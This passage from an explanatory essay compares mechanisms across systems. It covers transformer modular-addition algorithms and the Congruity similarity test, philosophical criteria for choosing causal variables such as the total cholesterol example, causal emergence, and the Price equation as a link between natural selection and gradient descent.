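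The topological evidence uses Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a shape. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. In 100 networks of each type and depth, both kinds of transformer mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc in the first layer and moved towards those of a circle in later layers. This evidence is limited, because any solid lump without holes has the same Betti numbers as a disc.

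Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in these networks. Their evidence against it in the first layer is strong, although a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention had an extra term depending on a + b. But some of the original differences between the two kinds of attention remain. When they repeated the test of how changes to each embedding affect the scores, the discrepancy between the two kinds was 0.78, which is large, even though the test couldn't classify every network correctly. The work on doubled frequencies showed that a network can start with a disc and still end with scores that hardly depend on a − b. Both sets of measurements can be right, because the earlier tests mostly measured the end of the calculation and this study mostly measured the beginning.

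### One algorithm at a coarser grain

McCracken and colleagues also claim that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting the nearest points first and is the same method whatever data structure stores the points.

The exact theorem splits a problem into smaller ones. Suppose we want a sum modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, an evenly spaced set of numbers such as 3, 10, 17, ..., and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

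This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. The networks get a similar result from what McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. With n = 11, for example, the wave cos(2π × 3c/11) is positive when c is 3, 7, 0, 4 or 8, which are in steps of 4 modulo 11. The wave cos(2π × 2c/11) is positive when c is 10, 5, 0, 6 or 1, which are in steps of 6. Only 0 is in both sets. A neuron raises the scores of the answers in one approximate coset, with the largest increase in the middle, and the correct answer gets the highest total when the network adds up the neurons' contributions.

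The theory predicts that a network that chooses frequencies at random and adds their waves can clearly separate the right answer from the others using a number of frequencies that grows in proportion to log n. For example, to have at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the number of frequencies, the formula gives 4 frequencies for n = 59 and only 8 for n = 5,900.

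The experiments covered transformers with both kinds of attention and plain networks, each with one to four layers, and used prime and composite values of n. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, except in plain networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used all n/2 or so available frequencies. In most training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. With n = 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets, which suggests that they use the structure of the theorem where it is available.

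Unlike the discovery of the disc, this unification would hold even if the original account were correct. If some networks did add angles and others did average points, both would still count as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because the abstract description leaves out how a network calculates its waves. The same is true of another claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, that networks with a disc and networks with a torus share a solution because adding coordinates can flatten the torus into the disc. The shapes are still different, but the new description puts them in one family.

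Whether the coarser description is better depends on what someone wants to predict. Based on it, we would expect a transformer with either kind of attention to need only a few more frequencies when n is a hundred times larger. We can't use it to predict which sums a network will get wrong if an experimenter leaves it only one circle, and the two transformers that Zhong and colleagues compared gave different results in that experiment. McCracken and colleagues call the abstract algorithm a "computational-level" solution in Marr's sense. But it is better seen as a coarse description at the algorithmic level, because it covers frequencies and cosets, while a purely functional description would state only that the networks add modulo n.

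### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All of these studies began with an algorithm that someone had already described. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks work alike without knowing how either of them works. They call two explanations of a network's behaviour equivalent if any network that fits one also fits the other. Their test, Congruity, approximates this in three steps:

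1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task. These variants should still work in the same way.
2. Check whether each network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can convert each into the other with little error.
3. Repeat this with many variants, and count how often a network is closer to its own variant.

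If the two networks work in the same way, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a case where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for instance by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. For each solution they produced 100 networks with different sizes and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

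Networks with the same solution had high scores, as they should. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. By this measure, the sorting solutions are therefore related but not identical. A graded score suits the chains that Blass and colleagues describe, because neighbours can be very similar and the two ends very different without contradiction.

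The next test had language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters, complete the same kind of sentence as in the experiment with Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had traced the parts of the models that do this task and found that models within each family work alike, but that the families differ. Congruity scores matched this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Models in one family also share a design and much of their training, which might make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to this task. The hand-built networks are better evidence that the test detects algorithms, because their designs varied within each solution.

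Sun and Toneva avoid the word "algorithm" for what the networks share because they think people use it as though it didn't depend on a level of description. They prove that this leads to absurd results. If we count two networks as equivalent whenever they match on at least one level, then any two networks that give the same outputs on a task are equivalent, because we can describe each as a single step from input to output, and these descriptions are identical.

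Requiring a common, more detailed system that both networks describe doesn't help either, because we can always build one that runs both in parallel and averages their outputs. Similarly, a program that runs bubble sort and selection sort side by side and returns the list they agree on implements both. Requiring a one-to-one translation between the networks doesn't help if each has at least one unused part that can hold any real number, since that part can encode everything in the other network. In each case, the networks count as running the same algorithm just because they compute the same function.

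Congruity avoids this result because experimenters set the level of description when they choose the variants. If they change only idle parts, bubble sort and selection sort remain distinct. If they also count swapping one for the other as a harmless change, the test treats both as the same way of sorting.

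## Can the choice of variables be principled?

Researchers who can choose the level of description can choose one that gives the verdict they want. In target C of the drug example, relabelling a variable revealed a likeness that was already there, but a similar change can create one. Suppose moving a switch up turns on a lamp in one house, while the switch in another house has no wires. We can define a variable that is 1 in the first house when the switch is up, and 1 in the second when someone turns on the lamp with a button on its base. Both houses then follow the same rule, but only because we defined the variable to make that happen.

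Redescribing a system can change what counts as a single cause, even when no information is added or lost. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers pairs of particles on a line, where neither particle affects the other. We can describe a pair by its two positions, or by the midpoint and the separation (the first position minus the second), and can calculate either description from the other. The starting positions are independent and have the same normal distribution, so the midpoint and separation are independent too. Watching undisturbed pairs therefore gives no reason to prefer one description. But pushing one particle changes one variable in the first description and two in the second. Spirtes points out that whether an action is a manipulation of a particular variable depends on what other variables the model contains.

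Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general. He takes it to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, then explores how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose a set.

### Woodward's criteria

The philosopher James Woodward defends an interventionist theory, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. Under this theory, almost anything that can take at least two values can be a variable. In 2016 Woodward proposed criteria for choosing among possible variables, though each criterion applies only if other things are equal.

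One criterion is that a variable should be a clear target for intervention. Body mass index is a doubtful case. People can lower it by exercising, eating less or taking up smoking, with very different effects on how long they live. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that questions about whether obesity shortens life are therefore too vague unless someone specifies the intervention. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, accepts that the index is only a coarse proxy for a long list of bodily factors, but replies that their effect isn't ill-defined just because they are hard to measure. This reply supports using those factors as variables more than it supports using the index.

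We should also be able to set each variable independently of the others. Suppose a train can reach a station by a left-hand or a right-hand track, and a signaller sends it down the right-hand one. If one variable records which track the train takes, the train's arrival doesn't depend on the signaller's choice, since it arrives either way. If we use two variables, "on the left track" and "on the right track", and hold the first at "no", the train's arrival does depend on the second. But if the train must take one track or the other, nobody can set both variables to "no", so a single variable is better. Conversely, McDonald draws on Woodward in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* to argue that two things that can occur together should not be values of one variable.

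A variable is a better choice if people can measure and change it in practice. They can do this with the pressure of a gas, but not with most of the quantities we could define from the positions of its molecules. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) gives such practical considerations a larger role, and justifies choices of variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. These limits may explain why scientists use a variable without showing that it is the best one for comparing two systems.

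Woodward also prefers variables whose relations are stable, meaning they still hold when background conditions change. If we ignore air resistance, the distance a ball travels depends on its release speed and angle in the same way for heavy and light balls. A rule based on how hard someone throws would have to change with the ball's weight.

Good variables allow a sparse description, with few causal arrows. In a sink with separate hot and cold taps, each tap affects only one variable if we describe the water by its hot flow and cold flow, but affects both if we use total flow and temperature. In a sink with a single lever that moves up for flow and sideways for temperature, total flow and temperature give the sparser description. The two sinks can produce the same water, so the best variables depend on how each sink works.

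### Total cholesterol

Variables should also have unambiguous effects. Total cholesterol is the standard example of one that doesn't, introduced by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines in 2004. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) describes it as the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which prevents it. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so the real causes may be different, but the example requires only that the two parts have different effects.

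Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 more units of LDL raise the risk of heart disease by 2 percentage points and 10 more units of HDL lower it by 1. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 units then depends on the mix:

| Rise in LDL | Rise in HDL | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | +4 |
| 10 | 10 | +1 |
| 6⅔ | 13⅓ | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | −2 |

Now suppose that people with high totals mostly have extra LDL in one population and extra HDL in another. A researcher who measures only the total might find that each unit adds 0.2 points of risk in the first population and removes 0.1 in the second. The two populations seem to have opposite mechanisms, but the same rule holds in both:

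change in risk = 0.2 × change in LDL − 0.1 × change in HDL

In a selection diagram with only total cholesterol and the disease, the disease needs a mark. If the diagram contains LDL and HDL, only those two need marks, and the finding about how they affect risk carries over. This could also explain why a fall in cholesterol gave less protection in target B than in the source in the earlier drug example. If more of the fall in target B was in HDL, the two populations might share a mechanism that the variable "cholesterol falls" concealed.

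Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a clinical trial in which patients on one diet have medium total cholesterol and patients on another have high total cholesterol. The first group has 20 per cent less heart disease. Even with no confounding or random error, this result doesn't establish the effect of total cholesterol, and neither would a larger trial of the same diets. A different diet could produce the same totals from a different mix of cholesterol types, and so have a different effect on heart disease.

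Choosing the wrong variable can even reverse the direction of a causal arrow. Casini and colleagues suppose that HDL and LDL are independent and that each causes a different disease. The diseases are then unrelated in the population. But among people with the same total cholesterol, those with more HDL have less LDL, so people with one disease are less likely to have the other. Two separate causes of a common effect are also unrelated until someone holds the effect fixed, so a standard search algorithm would draw arrows from both diseases to total cholesterol.

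Casini and colleagues propose to detect the problem by looking for the independent sources of variation behind the data and checking whether any of them affects only the suspect variable. No source affects only the total, since it changes only when LDL or HDL does. In their framework, this and the pattern of dependence just described are enough to show that the total is ill-defined.

A variable can be ill-defined for one purpose and acceptable for another. If eating dairy products raises LDL and doesn't affect HDL, its effect on total cholesterol is unambiguous. Dong similarly argues that an intervention is well-defined only relative to an effect of interest. Interventions on total cholesterol may be ambiguous for heart disease but not for other health outcomes.

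### No more and no less than the effect requires

Although the cholesterol example favours finer variables, the principle of proportionality, which Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, often seems to favour coarser ones. It holds that a cause should be exactly as specific as its effect requires. In Yablo's example, a pigeon pecks at anything red and nothing else. If it pecks at a scarlet target, "the target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because any other shade of red would have had the same effect. The idea resembles Shapiro's proposal to ignore differences that are not causally relevant to a function.

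In Woodward's 2010 version, the possible values of the cause should correspond to those of the effect. The values "red" and "not red" correspond exactly to "peck" and "no peck", but a variable that lists every shade does not, since a change from scarlet to crimson makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this version doesn't favour red. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so a variable with just those two values matches the effect as well as one with the values "red" and "not red". A similar low-level variable exists for any event that has a cause. Its two values are the exact state that occurred and one exact state that would have led to a different outcome.

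An obvious repair is to require variables to cover every relevant possibility, but Franklin-Hall argues that this makes causes much too abstract. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The variable that covers the most possibilities then has two values, "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these". Similarly, if the number of rabbits fell because there were more foxes, an ecologist explaining the fall would have to cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake", and scientists don't give explanations like this.

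Requiring stability does not rule out the long list. The list works only if many background conditions hold. The red target needs light, for example, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. We can add these conditions to the variable, though, so that it becomes "red target and light, or food and moving air", and so on. The resulting variable matches the effect, covers every possibility and works whatever the background. But to define it, someone must already know every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck.

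McDonald replies that the set of relevant possibilities depends on the context. If the target comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, the scarlet–cyan variable covers every possibility and is acceptable. Otherwise it leaves out most colours. Her requirement that a variable's values exclude each other also rules out the long list, since someone can tickle a pigeon while showing it a red target.

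Woodward similarly replies that colour and tickling should be separate variables because they can vary independently. Only a model that keeps them separate can predict what happens if someone blindfolds the pigeon and tickles it. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, also thinks that interventionism can explain the preference for moderately abstract explanations, because they strike the right balance between specificity and generality.

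These replies deal with Franklin-Hall's strangest variables, but they don't fully justify high-level explanation. Woodward accepted that his earlier wording failed, and now prefers whichever variables more fully show how the effect depends on its causes. By this standard, red is better than the scarlet–cyan variable but no better than a complete table of shades with the pigeon's response to each, because the table contains the same information about pecking. Proportionality therefore allows us to use the coarse variable but doesn't require it. This may be enough for comparing systems. Two pigeons that peck at all and only red things share a mechanism for pecking, and we can say so without claiming that red is the only correct variable.

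### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the best grain can be calculated. Imagine that an experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and records the next state each time. Effective information measures how much the chosen state tells us about the next one:

EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state | do(state))

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The score is high if each state reliably leads to a single next state and different states lead to different ones, so it is like a graded version of Woodward's one-to-one match. Hoel calls it causal emergence when a coarser description of the same system has a higher score.

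An invented system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it stays where it is. The overall uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits, and the average uncertainty after setting the current state is 1.19 bits, so EI is 0.81 bits. Now suppose we group states 1, 2 and 3 together as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the coarse description has a higher EI, 1 bit, although it leaves out detail.

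The gain comes from changing how often the experiment puts the system in A. Setting the four states equally often puts it there three-quarters of the time, while setting A and B equally often puts it there half the time. If we kept the original proportions, the coarse description would score 0.81 bits, the same as the fine one. The gain also depends on how we list the fine states. If we divide state 4 into three states that move at random among themselves, the fine score rises to 1 bit and the gain disappears, even though A still leads to A and B to B.

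Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised Hoel's theory in 2022, partly because this equal weighting comes from outside the system under study. They also showed that interventions on the theory's coarse variables can be ambiguous. Suppose state 3 now moves to state 4 in 30 per cent of cases, while states 1 and 2 never do. Setting the system to A is then ambiguous, like raising total cholesterol, because the result depends on which state in A the experimenter uses. The coarse description still scores higher, at 0.76 bits against 0.69.

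Hoel's later version, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), is based on determinism, which is how reliably a cause leads to one effect, and specificity, which is how far different causes lead to different effects. Both range from 0 to 1, and the score is

determinism + specificity − 1

For the original four-state system, this gives 0.41 for the fine description and 1 for the coarse one. The new theory measures what each scale adds, going from fine to coarse, instead of selecting a single best scale, so here the coarse scale would add 0.59. Because the score is relative to the number of states, dividing state 4 no longer removes the coarse scale's advantage.

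This is an improvement, and it fits the idea that a system can have real causal structure at several scales. But someone still has to supply the list of fine states, and the score covers the system's behaviour as a whole. A doctor can't use it to decide whether to measure total cholesterol or LDL, since that depends on which outcome the doctor wants to predict.

### Few changes between settings

The other formal proposal is directly about comparing systems. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). In a causal model without hidden common causes, the joint distribution of the variables is a product of mechanisms:

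P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × ... × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

According to the hypothesis, a small change in the distribution usually alters only a few of these factors. A description that gets the causes wrong tends to spread the change over more of them. For example, altitude affects temperature. Towns in a flat country and a mountainous one with a similar climate differ in their distribution of altitudes, but the temperature at a given altitude is about the same. If we wrongly treat temperature as the cause of altitude, the factors become the distribution of temperatures and the distribution of altitudes at a given temperature. Both differ between the countries, because the mountainous country has more cool towns and a cool town there is more likely to be high up.

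The hypothesis can help find causal arrows. Ronan Perry and colleagues proved in 2022 that counting the changed mechanisms identifies the right causal graph with high probability, if the hypothesis is true and there are enough different settings. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a related conjecture in 2019 that a model with the correct causal direction adapts fastest to new data, because fewer of its parts have to change. Rémi Le Priol and colleagues found that this is true when the cause changes, but that the model with the arrow reversed can adapt faster when the effect changes.

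Choosing the variables themselves is harder. In the cholesterol example, the hypothesis gives the right answer, since the rule for heart disease changes between populations if we use total cholesterol but stays the same if we use LDL and HDL. But merging everything into one variable guarantees that at most one mechanism changes. So counting changes is a fair way to compare descriptions only if they contain the same information.

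Even then, the answer depends on which settings someone compares. Suppose two particles of equal mass are joined by a spring and slide without friction along a tray. If a magnet pulls only the first particle, one mechanism changes when the system is described by the particles' positions, and two change when it is described by their midpoint and separation. If someone tilts the tray instead, gravity pulls both particles equally, so the mechanisms for both positions change, but only the midpoint's changes in the other description. So the hypothesis favours positions for the magnet and midpoint and separation for the tilt.

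It is also not always true that few mechanisms change. Many may change together when biologists remove a gene and the rest of the genome compensates. The sparsest description could then be a coarse one that hides the compensation, as the model with only the drug and the outcome did for target B.

Using the hypothesis to decide what two systems share can be circular. If we choose the variables that make the systems differ least, we can't cite how little they differ as evidence that they are alike. An unrestricted alignment map raises the same problem, because it can create the match it is supposed to detect.

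Researchers can break the circle by testing the variables on data they didn't use to choose them. A researcher with data from ten cities could choose variables that minimise the changes in mechanisms among nine, then check how many mechanisms change in the tenth. With only two systems, the researcher could choose the variables using one set of interventions and test them on another. Target B, for instance, matches the source when doctors give the drug, but not when they lower cholesterol by diet. Without a separate test, a small number of differences shows only that some choice of variables makes the systems look alike.

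### Privileged, purposeful or conventional?

Some philosophers hold that certain variables are privileged because they correspond to real divisions in nature. David Lewis distinguished natural properties from gerrymandered ones. This distinction would exclude the variable for the switch with no wires, but it is hard to say how anyone would identify the natural properties. Franklin-Hall is wary of the idea because a philosopher who takes the natural properties from the sciences is close to copying scientists' choices without explaining them. Naturalness alone also would not determine which pair of variables to use for the particles on the tray, since positions, midpoints and separations are all legitimate physical quantities.

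At the other extreme, pure convention doesn't seem to explain the choice either. Anyone can define a strange variable, but conventions can't determine what happens when someone acts on it. If doctors agreed to describe patients by total cholesterol alone, their advice in the example above would still help some patients and harm others. A manufactured variable, like the one that lists every circumstance in which a pigeon pecks, can be made accurate only by putting the answers into its definition.

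The remaining position is that the choice of variables depends on a purpose but is also constrained by facts. Woodward holds that once someone has a definite goal, such as explaining heart disease, the system under study determines which variables serve that goal. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a post on the Brains philosophy blog, endorses a related standard, by which an account of causal reasoning is good if it helps people achieve their goals as agents. Dong suggests replacing the question "Is X a cause?" with "Should we use X as a cause in this kind of study?"

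McCain describes Michael Strevens's objection that interventionism defines a contributing cause relative to a set of variables, so whether X contributes to Y depends on one's point of view. But choosing different variables mostly changes the question being asked. In the cholesterol example, there is no single answer to whether raising the total raises the risk, but anyone can check whether raising LDL raises the risk while HDL stays the same.

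This middle position accounts best for the examples. It explains why total cholesterol is a poor variable for predicting heart disease, why separate taps and a single lever need different descriptions, and why Craver found that convention only partly determines when mechanisms are of the same type. It also allows two systems to share a mechanism under one good description but not under another. A level tray and a tilted one share no mechanism if we describe the particles by their positions, but share one if we describe them by midpoint and separation. We can use one tray to learn how fast the spring oscillates in the other, but not to predict where the first particle will be in ten seconds.

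## In what sense do evolution and gradient descent follow the same rule?

With a suitable choice of variables, one short equation describes both natural selection, which changes how common different types are in a population, and gradient descent, which adjusts a single list of numbers. The equation grew out of work by George Price, who in 1970 found a general way to describe how selection changes the average of a trait.

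### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has the value zᵢ for some trait. A generation later its descendants make up a fraction qᵢ′ and have the value zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The type's relative fitness is wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, so a type with w = 1.2 has become 20 per cent more common. The average of w is 1, because the fractions add up to 1 in both generations.

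The old mean of the trait is Σ qᵢzᵢ and the new mean is Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the first from the second gives

change in mean = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The first sum is the covariance of fitness and the trait, and the second is an average weighted by fitness. So

change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance term is the effect of selection. The other term, transmission, covers differences between parents and offspring, such as those due to mutation.

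For example, suppose half the birds in a population have beaks 4 mm long and half have beaks 6 mm long, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. If offspring have the same beaks as their parents, the mean length rises from 5 mm to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 mm. The rise of 0.2 mm equals the variance of beak length (1) times the slope of fitness on beak length (0.4/2 = 0.2).

With several traits, the selection term becomes

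change in mean traits = M f

M is the covariance matrix, with each trait's variance on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. The selection gradient f lists the slope of fitness on each trait with the other traits held fixed. Biologists often call this the Lande equation, after Russell Lande's work in the 1970s. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) replaces M with a matrix G, which normally includes only the variation that offspring inherit. If some birds have long beaks only because they ate well as chicks, selection can favour them without lengthening their offspring's beaks. The version with M includes this as a change caused by selection, which transmission then cancels.

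### Force, metric, bias and noise

Gradient descent on a loss is the same as gradient ascent on a reward, if we define the reward as minus the loss. Each step is

change in parameters = step size × gradient

Gradient descent is the Lande equation with an M that has the step size on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The regression slopes in f also approach the gradient as a population becomes concentrated around its mean.

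Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the likeness to many other procedures with the formula

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or parameters. The force f pushes towards better performance, and the metric M rescales that push in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is noise that averages to zero.

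| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of traits in the population | Slopes of fitness on traits | Changes in transmission | Random drift |
| Bayesian updating | Covariance of parameters under the prior | Slopes of relative likelihood on parameters | None | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None | None |
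| Stochastic gradient descent | Step size, the same in every direction | Gradient | None | Error from using a sample of the data |
| Adam | Step size, adjusted for each parameter | Gradient | Momentum from past gradients | Error from using a sample of the data |

Newton's method takes long steps where the slope changes slowly and short steps where it changes fast. Adam, an algorithm widely used to train neural networks, shortens the step for parameters whose recent gradients have been large, and keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier steps.

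Bayesian updating revises the probabilities of hypotheses from data, using the same arithmetic as the beak example. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 40 or 60 per cent, and both are equally likely. After one head, the relative likelihoods are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, the same as the birds' fitnesses. The expected chance of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

### How the shared form can hide a difference

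Suppose longer legs raise fitness in some animal and longer arms lower it, so that f = (1, −0.5). Both traits have a variance of 1, but animals with long legs tend to have long arms, and the covariance is 0.8. Selection then changes the means by

legs: 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6

arms: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3

Arms evolve to be longer even though longer arms reduce fitness, because they come with longer legs. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1 lengthens legs by 1 and shortens arms by 0.5. Both processes have the form M f, but they change arm length in opposite directions.

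Both still improve performance at first. The expected gain is the force multiplied by the movement, which is 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 for selection and 1.25 for gradient ascent. If M stayed the same and there were only one peak, small steps of either kind would eventually reach it. With several peaks, the two routes could end at different ones.

The result of gradient ascent also depends on the units. Suppose performance rises by 2 for each extra metre of some length, and the step size is 0.1. Gradient ascent adds 0.2 metres. In centimetres the slope is only 0.02, so the same step size adds 0.002 centimetres. Selection doesn't have this problem, because the variance changes with the units too. If the variance is 0.01 square metres, selection adds 0.02 metres. In centimetres the variance is 100 square centimetres, so selection adds 2 centimetres, which is the same length.

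The contrast between evolution and gradient ascent can even disappear if we change the variables. For example, a network might have two parameters and two behaviours. The first behaviour equals the first parameter, and the second equals 0.8 times the first parameter plus 0.6 times the second. The reward's slopes on the behaviours are again 1 and −0.5, so its slopes on the parameters are 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. One step of gradient ascent changes the parameters by these amounts, which changes the first behaviour by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.3.

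Selection produced these same changes in the legs and arms. Gradient ascent treats the parameters as unconnected, but a parameter that affects several behaviours connects them, much as shared genes can connect traits. So whether the two processes agree in this example depends on whether we compare the animal's traits with the network's parameters or with its behaviours.

### Evolution strategies and the smoothed reward

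Evolution strategies resemble natural selection more closely because they try many variants, but they also estimate a gradient. At each step the program draws variants x from a bell curve centred on the current parameter θ, with variance σ², and records the reward F(x) for each. The variants' average reward is a smoothed version of F, because it combines the values of F around θ.

If we move θ slightly, the average reward changes only because some variants become more likely and others less so. For a bell curve, the probability of drawing x changes at a relative rate of (x − θ)/σ². Weighting the rewards by this rate gives

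slope of smoothed reward = E[F(x)(x − θ)]/σ² = Cov(F, x)/Var(x)

The right-hand side is the slope of a regression of reward on the parameter, like the force in the Price equation. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the equivalent formula for many parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) explains that the method works even if the reward has jumps, because it never has to differentiate F.

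Suppose the reward is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, with θ = −1 and σ = 1. The reward is flat around −1, so gradient ascent doesn't change θ. But about 16 per cent of the variants are positive, and the smoothed reward has a slope of 0.24, so an evolution strategy increases θ. If the reward were the chance of surviving, the survivors' mean would be about 0.5, a rise of about 1.5. This matches a result of Lande's that Grimmer uses, that selection moves the mean of a bell-shaped population by its variance times the gradient of the *logarithm* of mean fitness. Here the variance is 1 and that gradient is 0.24/0.16, or about 1.5.

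The smoothed reward can have a different slope from the original, which makes the estimate a biased estimate of the original gradient. *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019) reports that the bias doesn't hinder training in practice and that the smoothed reward is often easier to climb. Smoothing lowers a narrow peak more than a broad hill. Similarly, in populations of digital organisms with high mutation rates, types that tolerate mutation can outcompete types with higher peak fitness, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest".

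The link between evolution and gradients doesn't require a population. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network that receives random mutations and keeps each one with a probability that depends on its effect on the loss. This procedure matches gradient descent with added noise, but the match is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations.

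### Where natural selection departs from this picture

An evolution strategy draws new variants at every step, but a living population inherits its variation, and selection uses it up. Suppose a population has a variance of 1 near a fitness peak where the logarithm of fitness has a curvature of −1. By a formula in Grimmer's paper, the variance falls to 0.5 after one generation without mutation and to 0.33 after two. The variance acts as the learning rate, so the population responds less and less to selection until mutation restores some variation. CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy, reshapes its distribution of variants to favour directions that worked before, whereas natural mutation isn't guided by which changes will help.

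Sexual reproduction adds recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents and can break up a combination of genes that works well. Gradient descent on a single set of parameters has no equivalent of recombination.

In finite populations, types also become more or less common by chance, which is called drift. Suppose each member of the next generation copies a randomly chosen parent. If a gene with no effect on fitness starts at 50 per cent, its frequency typically shifts by about 7 percentage points in one generation of 50 individuals, and by 0.7 points in one of 5,000. Evolution strategies have sampling error too, but the person running the program can reduce it by drawing more variants.

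Finally, an organism's fitness may depend on the traits of others in its population. A tree that is taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height. But if every tree grows taller, none gains any light and all have used more resources to grow wood. The selection gradient points towards taller trees at every stage, yet the population's average fitness doesn't rise.

Mean fitness can fall even when fitnesses are fixed, because mutation may lower it more than selection raises it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the Price equation in such a model and finds that mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

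### How much does the common form establish?

Frank states that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis", and when deriving it he calls it "simply a notational partition of change". Any change would fit it. If waves wash the smaller pebbles off a beach, the average weight of the pebbles rises by the covariance between weight and relative survival, as the Price equation requires. A program that changed a network's parameters according to the digits of π would also fit, since we could put all the changes in the term b. For a similar reason, an unrestricted alignment map fits every algorithm to a network.

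*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the Price equation's claimed universality as a mere tautology, and that Frank considers this a strength. Critics also object that the equation doesn't predict evolution beyond one generation, because each new generation needs a new covariance. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), Frank replies that any other method needs the same extra assumptions to predict further. That is a fair defence of the equation as a tool, but it also means that the predictions come from those assumptions, which can differ completely between a population and a neural network.

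Suppose a causal model of each process contains M, f, b, ξ and the resulting change Δθ. A selection diagram comparing the two would mark the first four variables, because the rules that determine them differ, and leave Δθ unmarked, because its rule is the same in both. For example, an engineer chooses M for gradient descent, while ancestry, mutation and past selection produce it in a population. The only mechanism the two processes share in this model is the addition that gives Δθ, and Frank defined the terms so that they would add up to it.

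The force can also mean different things in the two processes. A loss gradient measures how the loss would change if someone changed one parameter slightly and left the others alone, so it describes the effect of an intervention. A selection gradient is a regression slope. If birds with long beaks happen to live where there is more food, fitness may rise with beak length even though longer beaks don't help. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, accepts that such a decomposition is purely descriptive without assumptions about what would happen if one factor changed and the others didn't. With suitable assumptions, the slope can be causal. He cites James Lee and Carson Chow, who interpret the average effect of a gene as the result of an intervention in Pearl's sense.

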